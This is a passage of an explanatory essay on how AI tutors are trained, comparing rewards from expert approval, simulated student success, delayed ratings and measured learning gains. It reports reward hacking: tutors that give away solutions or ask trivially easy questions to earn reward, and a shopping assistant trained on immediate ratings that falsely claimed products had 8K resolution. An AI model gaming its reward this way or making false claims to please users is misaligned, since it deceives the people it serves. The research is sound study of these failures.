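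The weakness of this remedy is that it still relies on approval, in this case from teachers. A teacher reading a conversation can see whether the tutor asked a good question, but not whether the student could solve a similar problem the next day. Google's team acknowledges that it is unclear how well high marks from experts translate into learning. In a later British trial, students tutored by a supervised LearnLM did well on the next unit's questions. That doesn't settle the matter, because the trial didn't include Gemini without the extra teaching data.

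Good training data is also hard to get. According to *TeachLM* (2025), Google earlier tried collecting conversations from contractors posing as students, but the data was too noisy for training. A separately trained tutor also goes out of date whenever a better general model appears. Google therefore mixed its teaching data into Gemini's own training and tied the teaching behavior to written instructions. This keeps the tutor current, but withholding answers then depends on an instruction from a teacher or developer, which is missing when a student pastes homework into an ordinary chat.

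### Rewarding a simulated student's success

Developers can also ignore opinions and reward the tutor when the student succeeds. Training takes many thousands of conversations, so researchers have used language models as the students. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) had a small model tutor a simulated student through difficult mathematics problems. After each conversation, the student tried the problem again several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers.

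The researchers could also subtract a penalty if language-model judges decided that the tutor had given away the solution or been unhelpful. This penalty is separate from the one for drifting from the starting model. The table shows results on 500 new problems.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
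| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, for comparison | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to give answers. The student could still read the conversation when it tried the problem again, so telling it the solution was the surest way to make it succeed. In effect, the reward was an assisted practice score. User approval played no part, since nobody had asked people what they liked. A reward for quick success can therefore produce the same behavior as a reward for pleasing users.

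Even a small penalty of 0.5 made a large difference. The tutor gave away the solution less often than before training and still raised the student's success rate almost three times as much. With larger penalties, the success rate rose less, but the student didn't necessarily learn less, because some of the lost successes would have been copied answers. For the same reason, LearnLM's small rise is not evidence that it teaches badly.

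Scarlatos and colleagues rewarded the tutor for a narrower outcome, the student's next reply. They collected several possible tutor messages at each point in a conversation and used a model to predict whether the student would respond correctly to each. GPT-4o also scored the messages on teaching quality, including whether they withheld the final answer. The researchers gave the two scores equal weight and trained a small model to produce messages more like the higher-scoring ones.

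The trained tutor had a 65% predicted chance of getting a correct reply from the student, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors in the original conversations. It almost never gave the final answer. It mostly learned to ask easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and the student gets the profit wrong. GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total, while the trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

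That may be a good next step for a student who is confused about dozens and half dozens. But a tutor can keep earning this reward by cutting every problem into pieces so small that the student never has to decide what to do. A rule against giving away the answer doesn't prevent this, because the student still types every number.

The predicted success rates are also weak evidence about real students. The researchers used the same prediction model to train and test the tutor. Two university students who ranked the messages by how likely each was to get a correct reply also put the trained tutor first on average, but they barely agreed with each other. Simulated students don't get bored or switch to another chatbot, so training only on them doesn't teach a tutor to recognize when a real student wants to stop.

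### Ratings after the consequences

Developers could still train on users' ratings but collect them later, when people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with assistants that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the researchers had simulated what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

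In the shopping task, training on immediate ratings made simulated customers more satisfied but left them worse off. The researchers scored each outcome as −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product at a good price. This score fell below zero as satisfaction rose. When one customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the options had it, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did. Training on later ratings raised both satisfaction and the purchase score.

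Language models played the customers and gave the ratings during training, but Liang and colleagues also report that the version trained on later ratings improved both measures in a study with people. Their work is the clearest demonstration of how training on approval can harm the people who approve. However, it concerns false claims about products, whereas a correct solution to a homework problem doesn't mislead anyone.

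For a tutor, the equivalent would be to let students take an unassisted test and see their scores before comparing the two tutors. One drawback is that the company would have to wait for their feedback. If the test is a week later, the wait is at least a week, and if it is a month later, the company might already have released a new model.

Students would also find their results harder to interpret than customers do. A customer who ordered an 8K television can see if the one delivered isn't 8K, but a student who gets 60% on a test doesn't know whether the other tutor would have led to 50% or 70%. To help students judge, the company would have to show them how similar students scored with each tutor, and once it had those scores, it could use them instead of the students' judgments.

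Simulating the consequences avoids the delay, but it is harder for a tutor than for a shopping assistant. A simulator can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, because the answer is the same whatever the assistant told the customer. To predict what a student will remember from a conversation, it needs an accurate model of how people learn. Any mistake in that model would give the tutor a new way to earn a reward without teaching, as the very easy questions did.

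### Measured learning gains

The most direct remedy is to measure what people learn. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) did this with practice for the GRE, an American graduate school admission test. The 2,383 participants took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test without help. All of them had about five minutes to review their mistakes before the second test.

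Scores rose about 6 percentage points more with an AI tutor than with the videos, and about 7 points more with a human tutor. The AI and human tutors were equally effective, within the margin the researchers had chosen, across the mathematics and verbal tests combined, although the verbal results alone didn't establish this.

Teachers' judgments may also be a poor substitute for test scores. In a second study, expert GRE tutors compared lesson plans written by the AI models and clearly preferred some models' plans to others'. But the 12 AI tutors that worked on both tests didn't differ detectably in how much people learned from them (p = .755). The experts particularly liked plans by Anthropic's Opus models, yet people who studied with Opus 5 gained 12.6 points on average, compared with 13.0 for GPT-5.4 mini, a small, cheap model whose math answers students disputed more often than any other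 model's.

This doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Each AI tutor had only about 160 sessions, so its average gain has a margin of error of more than 2 points in either direction. Differences that would matter to a school could easily fall within that margin.

The same uncertainty makes learning gains a very expensive training signal. Individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. By a standard calculation, detecting a 2-point difference between two versions of a tutor would take about 1,000 people per version (somewhat fewer after adjusting for their first scores). Northcutt and colleagues paid each participant $50 for a session of up to two and a half hours, so at that rate one comparison would cost about $100,000 in payments alone. Preference training relies on thousands of comparisons, but each takes a person only about a minute.

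Developers are therefore more likely to use measured gains in test scores as a check before release, or to find signals that predict learning and are easier to collect. In the mathematics sessions, people who got more practice problems right on the first attempt also gained more on the test. But a tutor rewarded for correct first attempts could set easier problems, and in this study the AI tutors wrote both the problems and the answer keys. A signal that predicts learning may stop doing so once a model is trained to raise it.

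Before taking the second test, participants also rated how helpful the conversation had been for their learning. Northcutt and colleagues compare these ratings between tutors, but their analysis of what correlates with larger gains covers only reply speed, messages and practice. All 2,139 AI sessions have both a rating and a test result, so researchers could check whether the higher-rated tutors taught more, and whether people who gave higher ratings learned more than others with the same tutor.

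StudentBench can't show whether withholding answers matters, because every AI tutor had instructions to teach the method and not give away answers. A company could test this by using the same design and adding an assistant that gives a full solution to anyone who asks. StudentBench also didn't test students again weeks later.

### When the user only wants the answer

Maximizing learning would be the wrong goal for many conversations, even if learning could be measured perfectly. Someone who needs the dimensions of a fence may have no interest in algebra, and asking what they have tried would waste their time. It would also be paternalistic, since it would put someone else's idea of what is good for them ahead of what they want. None of the experiments supports doing this, because the lower scores were on tests taken without AI, which matter only if the person needs the skill.

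This is a good argument against making every assistant a hint-based tutor. It is also a fair complaint about some tutoring of people who do want to learn, as in the comment about LearnLM's reluctance to give a needed answer.

Respecting users' wishes sometimes means holding back the answer. In PersonaChatBench, tutors often did too much of the work for simulated students who had asked for hints. Solving a problem that someone asked to try alone overrides their wishes as much as refusing a request for the solution. By Deng and colleagues' measure, current models fail more often at leaving students the work they asked to do than at providing a demonstration.

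Sometimes the user isn't the only person with a say in how an assistant behaves. The teachers and developers Google consulted for *LearnLM* wanted tutors to keep following instructions such as "do not give away the answer" even when a student tries to get around them. This is as normal in a school as a teacher collecting phones before a test, but it is harder to defend when the user is an adult who pays for the assistant and has no teacher.

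The difficult case is an adult who chose a study mode on Sunday and demands the answer on Thursday night. The study mode is almost useless if the assistant always follows the latest request, but refusing every such request would make the earlier choice permanent. A reasonable compromise is to let people leave the mode at any time, but only by a deliberate step, so that they don't leave it out of momentary frustration.

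Preference training could account for these differences if companies recorded why each person was asking. Suppose that 60% of the people comparing replies just want a task done and choose the answer over the hint 95% of the time. The other 40% are trying to learn and choose the answer 27.5% of the time. Together they choose it 68% of the time, as in the earlier example. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the trained assistant then gives almost everyone answers. If the reward model is also given each person's purpose, training on the same comparisons produces an assistant that almost always gives answers to the first group and hints to the second.

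The assistant would still have to find out what each user is trying to do. It could look for signs of coursework, such as an exercise number, or ask one short question before helping. A student who wants the answer can still get it by falsely saying that an equation is for work.
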